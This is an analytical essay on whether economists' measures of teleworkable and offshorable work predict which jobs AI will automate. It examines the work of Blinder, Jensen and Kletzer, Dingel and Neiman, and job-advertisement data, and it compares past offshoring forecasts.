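# Do measures of teleworkable and offshorable work predict which work AI will automate?

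## The claim that remote work is the easiest to automate

Remote-capable work is work that people can do away from their employer's site, from home or from another country. Economists identify it in two main ways. In the 2000s, as companies moved call centres and programming abroad, Alan Blinder and others ranked occupations by how *offshorable* they were. Work is offshorable if someone in another country could do it with little loss of quality. In 2020, during the pandemic, Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman sorted occupations by whether they were *teleworkable*, meaning that a person could do the whole job from home. Both labels describe where work could be done. Many teleworkable jobs stay in offices, and offshorable work is not the same as realised offshoring, which is the work that has moved abroad.

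Researchers have since ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do or speed up. A popular claim links these rankings to the older ones by holding that remote-capable work is the easiest to automate, so AI will automate it first. Automation here means that AI does a task in place of a person, rather than helping the person do it. If the claim is right, the measures of teleworkable and offshorable work, which economists built for other purposes, also predict which work AI will automate.

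### Who makes the claim

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, summarized the claim as a "laptop rule" in December 2025. Storyboard18 reported the rule as saying that if someone can do a job entirely with a screen, keyboard, camera, speaker, microphone and mouse, the job is mainly cognitive, so advanced AI is more likely to be able to replicate it. Business Today (2025) quoted him calling such jobs "potentially at risk".

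In March 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy applied much the same rule in *US Job Market Visualizer*, which used a language model to score 342 US occupations from 0 to 10 for AI exposure. His instructions told the model that any job a person can do entirely from a home office on a computer is inherently at 7 or above. Fortune (2026) reported that construction labourers and roofers scored 1 and barbers scored 2. The chart spread the claim widely, but it can't be used to test the claim because the instructions guarantee that home-office jobs score high.

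The economist Nick Bloom, who studies working from home, was more selective. *WFH guru Nick Bloom says A.I. is already coming for fully remote jobs* (Thier, 2023) reported that in August 2023 he put call centres and data entry at "real risk". He was referring to jobs that were repetitive as well as fully remote, and he gave them five to ten years. TechSpot's *Employment experts warns that fully remote workers are most at risk* reported that he did not expect AI to threaten hybrid workers soon. The risk he described may have more to do with the jobs being repetitive than with their being remote.

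Journalists tend to drop such conditions. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) said that the more a job lends itself to telework, the easier it is to automate. Similar headlines also accompany a different claim, about employers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* summarised research by Gregor Schubert, which found that companies that embraced remote work early are adopting AI faster. That could be true even if remote work were no easier for AI than other work.

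### Frey and Osborne's reappraisal

*Generative AI and the Future of Work*, the academic paper behind some of the 2023 headlines, is more careful than they were. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated that 47% of jobs were exposed to advances in machine learning and robotics. They considered creative, social and unstructured manual work largely safe. Ten years later, when chatbots could hold fluent conversations, they reassessed that list in the new paper, which the *Brown Journal of World Affairs* published in February 2024.

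The claim about remote work comes from their reassessment of social tasks. Software can now bargain with a supplier or persuade a customer remotely, but it can't do so in person because it has no body. They concluded that software could potentially automate any task that people can do remotely.

Frey and Osborne immediately qualified this claim. Language models make things up, which puts a company's reputation at risk, so they expected firms to use AI mainly for transactional dealings and to keep people where a relationship matters. Their example is Amazon, which gives brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and uses AI to press for better terms on smaller contracts. Much of the work in both cases could presumably be done over email and video. The difference is how much Amazon stands to lose from a mistake, which telework measures don't capture.

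They did expect telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to vanish. But their list of jobs that seem likely to go also includes forklift drivers, who can rarely work from home. They also did not equate automation with fewer jobs. Cheaper copy editing might make books cheaper and create work elsewhere in publishing.

Public summaries turned a hedged claim about what is possible into a ranking of jobs by their risk of automation. The Oxford Internet Institute wrote in its press summary that "Remote jobs are more likely to be automated", and Tech.co went further with the headline *Remote Jobs Are the Most at Risk From AI, Experts Claim* (2023).

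Frey and Osborne's rule about remote tasks has held up better than their view of generative AI's limits, which now looks too cautious. They thought it was a mistake to call generative AI an automation technology in its 2023 form, because a person had to write the prompt and then select and edit the output. They also doubted that larger models would change much. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reported that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI (Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*).

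### The argument, and the step it leaves out

Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Everything a remote worker takes in and hands back passes through a computer.
2. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs on a computer with little human direction, act through that same channel.
3. Therefore AI agents can take over remote-capable work.

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, defines remote work as whatever a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection, so by his definition it all passes through a computer. Amodei defines "powerful AI" partly as a system with the same interfaces as a person who works remotely, so it can read and write, handle sound and video, operate a mouse and keyboard, and go online.

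It still does not follow that remote work is the easiest to automate. Sharing a channel with remote workers means that an AI agent faces no physical barrier to the job, but not that it would do the job well. A trainee who logs in to a company's ledger on the first morning has the same screen and keyboard as the bookkeeper who has kept it for twenty years, but no sensible employer would treat the two as interchangeable.

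Amodei's own definition separates skill from access, listing intelligence and superhuman skill as requirements alongside the interfaces. He writes that three years earlier, AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. Programmers already worked through a computer then, as they did in January 2026. The main change in between was that the models improved, which a list of teleworkable occupations could not have predicted.

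So the argument also needs the premise that agents are, or soon will be, competent at any work that can be done remotely. Its proponents usually offer this as a forecast. Legg speaks of advanced AI, and Karpathy instructs the scoring model that "the trajectory is steep" even where present systems fall short. On this reading, remote-capable work is roughly the work that an AI without a body could do if it were skilled enough. That seems right to me and is useful to know, but it doesn't predict which remote jobs AI will automate first. For example, it doesn't separate a data entry clerk from a novelist, since both can work from home.

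Remote workers also supply things that are not sent electronically. An accountant can send a signature as a file, but not the licence and liability behind it.

Calling remote work the easiest to automate also compares it with on-site work. Proponents point to the slow progress of robots, which is Barnett's starting point. Frey and Osborne cite Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. But they also warn that engineers often automate physical work by rearranging the surroundings. Cities replaced lamplighters by installing electric lights, eventually controlled from substations, rather than by building robots to carry ladders between gas lamps. Anyone who asked whether a machine could do each of the lamplighter's tasks would have called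 the job safe.

Newer work also identifies some on-site jobs as candidates for automation. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores US occupations by how well they suit reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error against a measure of success. Gas plant operators, railroad conductors and aircraft cargo supervisors rank low on general AI exposure but high on this index, because their results can be checked and their instruments give immediate feedback. Chief executives and musicians show the opposite pattern. The index measures exposure, and its creators expect actual automation to differ. Still, it suggests that how easily work can be checked matters at least as much as where it is done. The economist Luis Garicano makes a similar point with truck driving, his example of a "clean" job. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) describes it as close to a single task, repeated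 often and easy to verify.

### Tasks, occupations and O*NET

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish tasks from jobs. A task is one activity, such as checking an invoice against an order, and an occupation is a set of tasks. Most researchers in this field get these sets from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks, activities and working conditions of roughly 800 to 1,000 occupations, depending on how one counts.

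O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* defines bookkeeping clerks as workers who compute, classify and record numerical data to keep financial records complete. The task list in College Board's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* includes recording and analysing information in accounting software, checking postings for accuracy, and complying with company policies and the law. It also includes operating typewriters and copy machines. Such descriptions change slowly; an official O*NET career page from 2012, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, & Auditing Clerks*, describes the accounting-software task in identical words.

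Researchers typically score an occupation by labeling each of its tasks and combining the labels, and the result depends heavily on how they combine them. Barnett had the language model GPT-4o label every O*NET task as remote or not, and it labeled 34% as remote. But only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and 18% had all of their top three. Dingel and Neiman had judged whole occupations from survey answers about working conditions and classified 37% of US jobs as doable from home. Barnett suspects the gap is partly due to the measures' different purposes, since people in a pandemic accept a video call with the doctor that they might otherwise think inadequate.

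An average score also doesn't show how AI's abilities are spread across a job's tasks. Suppose AI can do half of one clerk's tasks completely and none of the rest, while for another clerk it can do half of every task. A simple average gives both jobs 0.5. The first clerk's employer might be able to reassign whole duties, while the second's would still need a person on every task.

Even if AI can do part of a job, an employer may not be able to split that part off. Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu write in *Messy Jobs* that "AI can automate a task inside a job without automating the entire job" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*). Garicano's favourite example is the bank manager who looks after small businesses. AI can research a client's finances well, but the manager needs to absorb that research before the meeting.

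### Three things a measure might predict

The claim that a measure "predicts automation" may mean that it predicts what AI can do, where people use AI, or what happens to jobs. Each meaning requires different evidence, and the answers can differ widely, as they do for bookkeeping.

The best evidence about what AI can do comes from giving AI systems whole pieces of real work and having competent people judge the results. Ratings are a cheaper substitute. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated whether a language model could make each O*NET task at least twice as fast, alone or with extra software. When Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic averaged those ratings in March 2026, office and administrative work, the group that includes bookkeeping clerks, averaged 90%. But a task can meet this standard even if a person still does it, as when a clerk uses AI to close the month's books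 in half the time.

Evidence of where people use AI comes from usage records and surveys of workers and firms. Massenkoff and McCrory matched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to O*NET tasks and built a measure of observed exposure, which gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person. Under the 2023 ratings, a language model could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but actual use covered 33%. Legal constraints, awkward software and the need for human checking can hold use back. Authorising drug refills, for instance, is rated as a task a language model could speed up, but the researchers had not seen Claude doing it. An employer might likewise own a system that can post invoices but keep a bookkeeper posting them because the auditor wants a name beside each entry. Records of Claude use would also miss firms that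 used a rival's model.

Employment, unemployment, hiring and wages all change for reasons other than AI, so only a comparison with similar workers less exposed to AI can begin to isolate its effect on jobs. During the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI, unemployment rose much more among the workers least exposed to it, who are more likely to have in-person jobs. Even a correct exposure score doesn't show whether AI will replace workers, complement them or create new demand, as CSEP points out in a critique of Karpathy's chart. Karpathy agrees, noting that software developers score 9 out of 10 but that demand for software could easily grow as each developer becomes more productive.

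The US had 1,532,400 bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* projects 85,600 fewer by 2035, a fall of 6%. That is a small decline compared with the 90% rating for office work, though the forecast could prove badly wrong. Across all occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory found that the Bureau's growth projections were slightly weaker where observed exposure was higher, by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 points of coverage. The 2023 capability ratings on their own showed no such relationship. If the bookkeeping jobs do disappear, the employment total alone will not be enough to tell whether clerks lost work to AI agents, ordinary accounting software or bookkeepers in Manila.

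## Measures of work that can be done from elsewhere

Statistics offices mostly count what has already happened, rather than what is possible, such as whether a bookkeeper in Manila could do an American clerk's job. Economists have therefore built their own measures of remote-capable work, using expert judgement, the places where people work, surveys, rules applied to O*NET and the text of job advertisements. Several of these methods put the total at around a quarter of US jobs, but their lists of jobs differ much more than their totals. A prediction about automation depends more on the list than on the total.

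### Expert judgement

Blinder (2009), in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, scored 817 US occupations from 0 to 100 by how easily the work could move abroad. He started by distinguishing personal services from impersonal ones. Personal services, such as child care, surgery and taxi driving, require the provider to be on the spot or face to face with the customer. Impersonal services, such as data entry and writing computer code, can be delivered electronically over long distances with little or no loss of quality. Both groups span the pay scale, with janitors and chief executives providing personal services and call centre operators and scientists providing impersonal ones.

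Blinder meant offshorability to be separate from whether a computer could do the work. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had sorted work into routine and non-routine by whether it followed rules that a computer could execute. Blinder expected some overlap between routine and offshorable work, because work that breaks down into simple steps is easier to send abroad. But he thought that statistical analysis and manuscript editing could go abroad too, although both take a good deal of judgement. He also gave the example of a scientist at a drug company, whose job is offshorable but probably not routine.

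To score an occupation, Blinder and his research assistant, Yanliang Miao, read its O*NET entry and asked up to three questions:

1. Does the worker have to be near a specific US location? If so, the occupation is non-offshorable.
2. If not, does the worker have to be near the rest of the work unit? If not, the occupation is highly offshorable.
3. If the worker does have to be with the unit, does the whole unit have to be in the US? If so, the occupation is hard to offshore. If not, it is offshorable.

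| Category | Score | Occupations | Jobs in 2004 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 59 | 8.2 million | Data entry keyers (100), bookkeeping clerks (84) |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | 151 | 20.7 million | Accountants (72), team assemblers (65) |
| Hard to offshore | 26–50 | 74 | 8.8 million | Travel agents (50), sales managers (26) |
| Non-offshorable | 0–25 | 533 | 92.6 million | Photographers (25), child care workers (0) |

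They then chose a number within each range by judging how much face-to-face contact the work needed. Financial analysts got 76 and sales managers 26. O*NET rates the importance of building and maintaining relationships at 84 out of 100 for both occupations. The gap between their scores came mainly from selling (62 for analysts, 78 for sales managers) and dealing with the public (28 and 74). The decision is sensible, but someone else could have scored the two occupations much closer together.

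The scale only ranks occupations, so a score of 100 does not mean that an occupation is twice as offshorable as one scoring 50, and no score is a probability. The total number of offshorable jobs depends on the minimum score Blinder counts as offshorable. A minimum of 51 gives 22.2% of 2004 jobs, 37 gives 25.6%, and 26 gives 29.0%. He thought 51 was clearly too strict, and his best guess for the next decade or two was 26–29%, though he expected only a fraction of those jobs to move offshore.

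These totals include a lot of factory work. Blinder gave the standard manufacturing job a score of 68, a choice he calls arbitrary, and gave welders 70, above credit analysts at 64. Welding jobs can move abroad because a whole factory can move and ship its products back. But welders can't work from home, and an AI agent that acts through a computer can't weld. Goods production therefore needs to be taken out before the scores are used to reason about AI agents.

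Blinder would have preferred an objective index and ran several checks on his subjective one. For one check, he ranked occupations mechanically using five O*NET attributes that suggest face-to-face work: maintaining relationships, caring for others, working with the public, selling, and social perceptiveness. O*NET rates the importance (I) and level (L) of each attribute. He scored how hard an occupation would be to offshore by summing I^(2/3) × L^(1/3) over the five attributes.

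The rank correlation between this index and his own scores was only 0.16. Telemarketers came 8th on his list and 208th on the mechanical one, presumably because the five attributes reflect that they sell to the public but not that they do so by telephone. He concluded that mechanical rankings are unreliable, and the ranking of telemarketers is plainly wrong. But the comparison covered only 259 occupations, nearly all of which he had already judged at least conceivably offshorable. It left out surgeons and child care workers, on whom the two rankings would surely have agreed, so the low correlation makes the mechanical index look worse than it is.

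He also hired a human resources professional to score the occupations without seeing his results. He reports that they agreed on whether an occupation was offshorable at all in roughly 80% of cases, with a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures don't match his table, where the two raters agree on 587 of 799 occupations, or 73%, which gives a kappa of about 0.44 by his formula. Among the 202 occupations that both considered offshorable, their rankings correlated at 0.38.

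In a third check, 901 MBA students at Harvard Business School repeated the exercise in teams, and their ranking correlated at 0.60 with Blinder's. This is the most encouraging of the three results, perhaps partly because the average occupation received more than 20 ratings, so individual quirks would tend to cancel out. One expert's score for a single occupation deserves less confidence than the ranking as a whole.

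### Geographic concentration

Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer tried to avoid such judgements by looking at where people already work. They introduced the method in a 2005 working paper, *Tradable Services*, and found substantial employment in services that economists had conventionally treated as untradable. They reasoned that if people can buy a service only locally, its workers will be spread across the country much as its customers are. Day care providers and fast-food outlets follow this pattern. If the workers cluster in a few places, as insurance workers do in Hartford, customers elsewhere must be buying from a distance. And if Americans already trade a service between cities, they could probably trade it between countries.

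Jensen and Kletzer (2010), in *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, compare each region's share of an industry's or occupation's workers with its share of the demand, and summarise the mismatch in a Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 when the shares match everywhere and rises towards 1 as the work gathers in places that account for little of the demand. They treat an industry or occupation as tradable if its coefficient is at least 0.1. In a country with two regions of equal demand, a 60–40 split of the workers would give a coefficient of 0.1.

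They chose that threshold because it works well for goods. Only 5 of the 92 industries in farming, mining and manufacturing fall below it, among them cement and concrete, which are too heavy relative to their price to ship far. Blinder reports that the threshold puts 38% of US workers in tradable occupations, but the breakdown by occupation in the 2010 chapter adds up to about 28%.

Blinder objected that some of the results were "plainly wrong, if not indeed bizarre". In a version Kletzer published in 2006, lawyers and judges came out as 96% tradable, just below computer programmers, and farmers as 65% tradable. Data entry keyers, telephone operators and billing clerks came out at 7%. One would expect nearly the reverse, since a judge has to sit in a particular court and a keyer can type anywhere.

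The method goes wrong because work can cluster or spread out for reasons unrelated to whether it can be done from elsewhere. Jensen and Kletzer list several of these reasons. Manicurists and acupuncturists gather in large cities because a big market supports specialists, and bellhops and casino supervisors gather where the tourists are. Work that gains nothing from scale may also stay scattered even though it could be done from elsewhere. In 2000, the year of the census behind the estimates, most offices of any size presumably employed someone to type in data, so data entry keyers lived everywhere.

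For forecasting, the method's more serious fault is that it misses movable work that is geographically scattered. Concentration reflects trade that has already happened, so the method will overlook work that new technology has only just made movable. The results can also differ between industries and occupations. Jensen and Kletzer class the accounting and bookkeeping industry as untradable but the occupation of bookkeeping clerk as tradable.

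Gervais and Jensen later developed this approach in *The tradability of services* (2019), using regional patterns of output and demand to estimate trade costs for 969 industries. They found that these costs were higher on average for services but varied considerably within each sector. The estimates give a finer scale than a single threshold, but the method still relies on where work has already moved to infer which work could move.

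In the 2010 chapter, Jensen and Kletzer added a second index, built from eleven O*NET work activities. Processing information and using computers raise an occupation's score, while caring for people, dealing with the public and inspecting equipment lower it. On this index, data entry keyers rank 7th of 457 service occupations and bookkeeping clerks 13th. They report considerable overlap with the geographic measure, but each measure has three classes, and only 41% of occupations fall into the same class on both. About 33% would match by chance, because the task index divides occupations into nearly equal thirds.

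Two of the eleven activities, making decisions and thinking creatively, lower an occupation's score. The index therefore partly measures how routine the work is, which Blinder had tried to keep separate. A correlation between such an index and automation might come from routineness and have nothing to do with location. The problem seems small here, since dropping both activities gives a ranking that correlates at 0.92 with the original.

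### Surveys of workers

Scores for whole occupations hide differences between the people in them. One secretary may work mostly by email while another runs a front desk. Blinder had put a quarter of customer service representatives in each of his four categories. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, concede that splitting occupations this way took "a lot of guesswork". They surveyed individual workers instead. In the summer of 2008, the survey company Westat telephoned 2,513 people for them, with a response rate of 17.9%.

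One of the survey's three measures relied on respondents to classify their own jobs. Interviewers contrasted a telephone survey-taker, who could be calling from a foreign country, with a barber or a waitress, then asked whether the respondent's own work could be done at a remote location. By this measure, 25.3% of jobs could be done remotely, counting half of the in-between answers as yes.

Blinder and Krueger based their inferred measure on questions about the work, rather than asking people to classify their own jobs. Interviewers asked how much face-to-face contact the job involved with people other than colleagues, how much of the work could be delivered by post, telephone or internet, and how much the quality would suffer. By this measure, 27.5% of jobs were offshorable.

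For the externally coded measure, Westat's coders read each person's description of their job and duties and rated the job's offshorability on a five-point scale. Following their instructions, they treated supervising people in the US, public speaking and repairing large objects as evidence against offshorability, and data analysis, telephone work and assembling products as evidence for it. By this measure, about 23% of jobs were offshorable. The three measures average roughly 25%, close to what Blinder had found by scoring occupations.

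Blinder and Krueger are too generous in concluding that the measures agree much more than they disagree. Any two of the measures agree on between 70% and 79% of jobs, but each rules out roughly three-quarters of all jobs, so two of them will often agree by chance. The coders and the self-classifying workers agreed 70% of the time, when chance would have given about 64%, and the kappa between them was only 0.19. Workers agreed with the coders in about 40% of the cases where the coders called their jobs offshorable. Even the two measures that both rely on workers' answers reached a kappa of only 0.47.

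The direction of the disagreement varied by occupation. The coders rated 81% of production jobs as offshorable, but only 14% of production workers said they could work remotely. In management, business and finance, 46% of workers said they could do their jobs remotely, while the coders rated only 16% of the jobs as offshorable. Blinder and Krueger favor the coders' ratings. They suspect that factory workers said they had to be in the factory without considering that the factory could be in another country.

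Some answers were certainly muddled. One man said he had to be on site because his work arrived through computer queues on a mainframe there. When Westat asked 197 respondents to explain their answers, about 12% gave reasons that didn't fit. But much of the gap probably arises because the workers and the coders were judging different things. The workers considered whether they could do their own jobs from somewhere else, which is close to asking whether the work is teleworkable, while the coders considered whether the work could leave the country. A factory job can move abroad if the factory does, even though the worker can't do it from home. A manager could easily work from home but may still need to know the staff and the local market. If that is right, the low kappa partly reflects the difference between teleworkable and offshorable work, rather than careless answers.

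Blinder and Krueger also asked people how much of the working day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. They expected repetitive jobs to be more offshorable but found no evidence of this. On the self-classified measure, 18% of the people who spent more than half the day on such tasks had offshorable jobs, compared with 32% of everyone else. The inferred measure showed a similar gap, while the coders' ratings showed essentially no difference.

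This result counts against treating remote-capable work as a stand-in for routine work. Bloom's warning concerned jobs that were both repetitive and fully remote, and in the survey those two qualities did not go together. But cleaners and kitchen staff presumably also spend much of the day on short, repetitive tasks, and their jobs can't move. The survey therefore shows that plenty of repetitive work has to happen in a particular place, but not whether repetitive desk work is easier to offshore than other desk work.

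### Rules applied to O*NET

In the spring of 2020, governments and employers wanted to know who could keep working during a lockdown. The question had changed from whether someone in another country could replace a worker to whether the worker could do the job at home. Dingel and Neiman listed conditions that rule out working from home and applied them to O*NET's surveys of workers.

Conditions on the work setting ruled out an occupation if most of its workers were outdoors every day, or if the typical worker wore protective equipment most of the time, was exposed to infection at least once a week or used email less than once a month. Conditions on work activities ruled out an occupation if its workers rated any of several activities as very important, including handling objects, operating vehicles, repairing or inspecting equipment, and working directly with the public. Occupations that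 met none of the conditions counted as teleworkable. They made up 37% of US jobs but 46% of wages, because they tend to pay more.

Such rules are useful because anyone can apply them and get the same result. Choosing the conditions takes judgement, but once they are set, nobody can change the classification of an occupation that looks wrong. The rules also inherit O*NET's limitations. Blinder had noticed that O*NET's category for communicating with people outside the organisation covers meetings as well as letters, telephone calls and email, and that it is important in the work of editors and telemarketers. The category for working directly with the public has the same problem, since people can do that work in person or by phone.

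The opposite error occurs when a job meets none of the disqualifying conditions but still goes badly from home. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kindergarten teachers, whom Dingel and Neiman class as teleworkable. The classification was right in the sense that teachers did hold classes over video during the pandemic. But the paper reports, on what it calls anecdotal evidence, that this was very hard on staff and that schools stopped as soon as normal teaching resumed. Kindergarten teaching now has one of the lowest shares of remote job offers of any occupation. Blinder, by contrast, assumed that college teaching could not move abroad because everyone believes remote teaching is vastly inferior, though he wrote that he was unsure whether he believed this or only hoped it.

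Both judgements are reasonable because they apply different standards. Blinder required little or no loss of quality, while Dingel and Neiman asked only whether the work could be done at home at all.

### Job advertisements

Hansen and colleagues measure whether employers offer remote work to new staff, not whether the work could be done remotely. They collected nearly 600 million online job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, covering January 2014 to June 2026. Three people labelled each of 10,000 short passages by whether it offered the right to work remotely at least one day a week. The researchers then trained a small language model on these 30,000 labels and used it to classify the remaining passages. An advertisement counts as offering remote work if any of its passages does.

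Searching for keywords would have been simpler but much less accurate. A care company might invite applicants to "work from home care facilities", which contains the phrase "work from home" but doesn't refer to remote work. The trained model's labels matched the human readers' labels on 98% of test passages.

Accuracy on the full collection is harder to judge. Only about 2% of all passages offer remote work, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many errors among the flagged passages. The team estimates that 63% of the passages the model flags do offer remote work. The true share is probably higher, because the team deliberately filled part of the test with confusing phrases such as "nursing home". Across occupations, the results for 2024 correlate at 0.93 with the share of people who reported doing paid work at home in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household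 survey.

In the US, the share of job advertisements offering remote work rose from about 3.5% in 2019 to between 9% and 10% in mid-2026. In the UK, it rose from about 2% to nearly 17%. The US figure is far below Dingel and Neiman's 37%. It is also below actual practice, since about a quarter of full US workdays in 2025 were worked at home or in another remote location. Many employers allow remote work without advertising it, or prefer to negotiate it with the person they hire, and the measure counts their jobs as not offering it.

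Counting job advertisements that offer remote work can also overstate how much work can be done remotely. A job that requires four days a week on site counts if the fifth can be worked from home. Advertisements for food preparation jobs were nearly 28 times as likely to offer remote work in 2025 as in 2019, though the 2019 share was tiny. The team attributes the increase to administrative and management posts, since serving food has to be done on site.

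Hansen and colleagues used the advertisements to test Dingel and Neiman's classification. In the occupations it classes as teleworkable, an average of 16% of US advertisements in 2025 offered remote work, compared with 4% in the others. The classification is therefore informative, but the share varied widely within each group, from almost nothing to 59% among the teleworkable occupations and from nothing to 38% among the others.

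Much of the remaining variation comes from employers. In 2025 Lockheed Martin offered remote work in nearly all its advertisements for managers, while Boeing, which competes for similar people in the same industry, offered it in roughly 10%. Three years earlier both companies had offered it in about half. Across 31,636 US employers, differences between broad industries account for only 9% of the variation. The team concludes that treating suitability for remote work as a purely technological constraint is misleading in many occupations, because it also reflects how managers choose to design jobs and run their organisations.

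Job advertisements are therefore a good guide to working arrangements, but they may not reliably predict automation. For example, when Boeing cut back its offers of remote work, its managers did not become harder for an AI agent to replace.

### Travel agents under the five measures

All these methods classify the clearest cases well. Blinder scored computer programmers at 100 for offshorability, and Kletzer's calculation also put them near the top. Travel agents are a more informative case, partly because Frey and Osborne named them among the jobs they expected AI to eliminate.

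| Measure | Total for the US | Travel agents |
|---|---|---|
| Blinder: expert scores | 22–29% of jobs | 50, one point short of the strictest cut-off |
| Jensen and Kletzer: concentration | 28% or 38% of workers | Tradable, going by the travel arrangement industry |
| Blinder and Krueger: survey | About 25% of jobs | No separate result; coders' instructions listed reservation clerks as easily offshorable |
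| Dingel and Neiman: O*NET rules | 37% of jobs | Not teleworkable |
| Hansen and colleagues: advertisements | 9–10% of advertisements | About one in three offers remote work |

Travel agents just miss being offshorable under Blinder's strictest definition, but he remarks that he does not really believe they are immune. He scored them 50 and gave 94 to reservation and ticket agents, who do similar work. By the logic of his three questions, the gap means that he thought a travel agency had to be in the US and a reservation centre did not. That was fair for an agency that served customers in a shop, but less so for one that took bookings by phone and email.

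Dingel and Neiman's rules probably exclude travel agents because the job involves working directly with the public. But about a third of advertisements for travel agents offered remote work before the pandemic, and about a third do now, among the highest shares for any occupation. Hansen and colleagues found similar mistakes for advertising sales agents and for interpreters and translators. Dingel and Neiman's manual classification seems to correct some of these errors, but it covers only broader groups of occupations.

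A researcher who used the telework rules to find jobs an AI agent could do would therefore have missed travel agents and translators, who work largely with words and information. The error would have come from how O*NET describes contact with customers, regardless of how capable the AI was.

### What the measures leave out

None of the five measures includes a price, so work can be rated offshorable and still stay where it is because moving it would cost more than it saved. The measures also don't show which countries would gain the work once it became tradable. Jensen and Kletzer stress that many occupations at the top of their list require a lot of education, which is where the US tends to have an advantage, so trade in those services could bring work into the country.

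The measures also leave out language, so an occupation's score stays the same whatever language its customers use. Yet Blinder thought that English-speaking countries had far more work at risk than others, and he and Krueger explain that this is because countries such as India have many more English speakers than German or French speakers. The measures account for trust only indirectly, through the idea that some work needs personal contact. A firm that lets its accountant work from home already knows the accountant, and it would want other assurances before sending its payroll to a contractor abroad.

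It is unclear how far measures of offshorability account for the law. Blinder and Krueger found that their coders rated 6.5% of jobs that need a government licence as offshorable, against 24.3% of other jobs, and they took this as support for the idea that licensing deters offshoring. But the coders' instructions did not mention licences. Much of the difference may arise because nurses, barbers and many other licensed workers see people in person, although a link remained after Blinder and Krueger controlled for broad occupation and industry. Their example of radiology shows the effect of licensing more clearly. The technology allows a doctor abroad to read an American scan, but licensing largely prevents it, so hospitals that send the work out tend to send it to cheaper places within the US.

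The largest omission from these measures is the difficulty of the work. Blinder and Miao deliberately set aside O*NET's data on the knowledge, skills and abilities each occupation requires, calling it "pretty much irrelevant to whether the job can be performed offshore". Mathematicians therefore score 96 and data entry keyers 100, and across the ranked occupations offshorability has almost no correlation with education (0.08). This makes sense for offshoring, because a mathematician's job would go to another mathematician abroad. Telework measures can also ignore difficulty, because the same person does the job from a different place. But an employer considering an AI system would first need to find out whether it can do the mathematics.

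## What was forecast for offshoring, and what happened

Most forecasts about offshoring date from the 2000s, so they offer a rare chance to check whether a measure of what could happen to a job predicts what does happen to it. Some forecasters predicted how many jobs would leave the US by a given year, while others estimated only how many could leave. The estimates of how many could leave were about four to sixteen times the best-known forecast of how many would, and people often quoted them side by side.

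### Forecasts of moves and estimates of potential

The best-known forecast of how many jobs would actually move came from the technology research firm Forrester. In 2002 it predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015, and in May 2004 it raised the figure to 3.4 million. Amble (2004), in *US jobs exodus accelerating*, reported that these jobs ranged from telemarketers and accountants to software engineers and chief technology officers, and paid more than $151 billion a year in total. Forrester raised its short-term forecast much more, from 588,000 jobs by the end of 2005 to 830,000. By its count, 315,000 jobs had already moved by the end of 2003.

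Forrester's analysts surveyed companies, made four trips to India and took briefings from vendors. They rated each category of job by the nature of the work, how automated it was, whether workers abroad had the skills, and how much outsourcing firms would need to invest in training. They then turned these estimates of potential into a forecast by fitting growth curves to four grades of offshorability. The curves presumably depended a good deal on the analysts' judgement, and some of the evidence came from companies that sold offshore services.

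Even so, the forecast was modest. Congressional Research Service (2006), a briefing for Congress, calculated that the 3.4 million jobs Forrester expected to move offshore might equal just 2% of US employment in 2015. Forrester's percentages imply that the affected categories held about 52 million jobs, so it expected 6–7% of them to move.

Estimates of how many jobs could be offshored were far larger. In a 2006 essay, Blinder first guessed that 42–56 million jobs were offshorable, or 30–40% of US jobs. About 14 million of these were in manufacturing and the rest in services. He classified whole industries, treating nearly all manufacturing as offshorable and nearly all health care as safe, which put a factory's advertising staff in the first group and a hospital's medical transcribers in the second. When he scored occupations instead, the range fell to 22–29%. He assumed that communications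 technology would improve steadily, without any breakthrough. He expected only a fraction of the offshorable jobs to move, but did not say what fraction.

Two other estimates came to 11%, though they measured different things. In 2005 the McKinsey Global Institute studied eight sectors and estimated that about 11% of the world's private-sector service jobs could move to developing countries within about five years. In 2003 Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll had estimated that 11% of all US jobs were at risk, counting only occupations in which companies were already sending some work abroad or planning to. Blinder thought this too narrow, because service offshoring had barely begun. Kroll refined the list in *State and Metropolitan Area Impacts of the Offshore Outsourcing of Business Services* and again found close to 15 million people in at-risk white-collar occupations. She too noted that not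 all of the jobs would move abroad.

| Forecaster | What the number counts | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | US service jobs that would move | 3.4 million | By 2015 |
| McKinsey | Private-sector service jobs worldwide that could move to developing countries | 11% | About five years |
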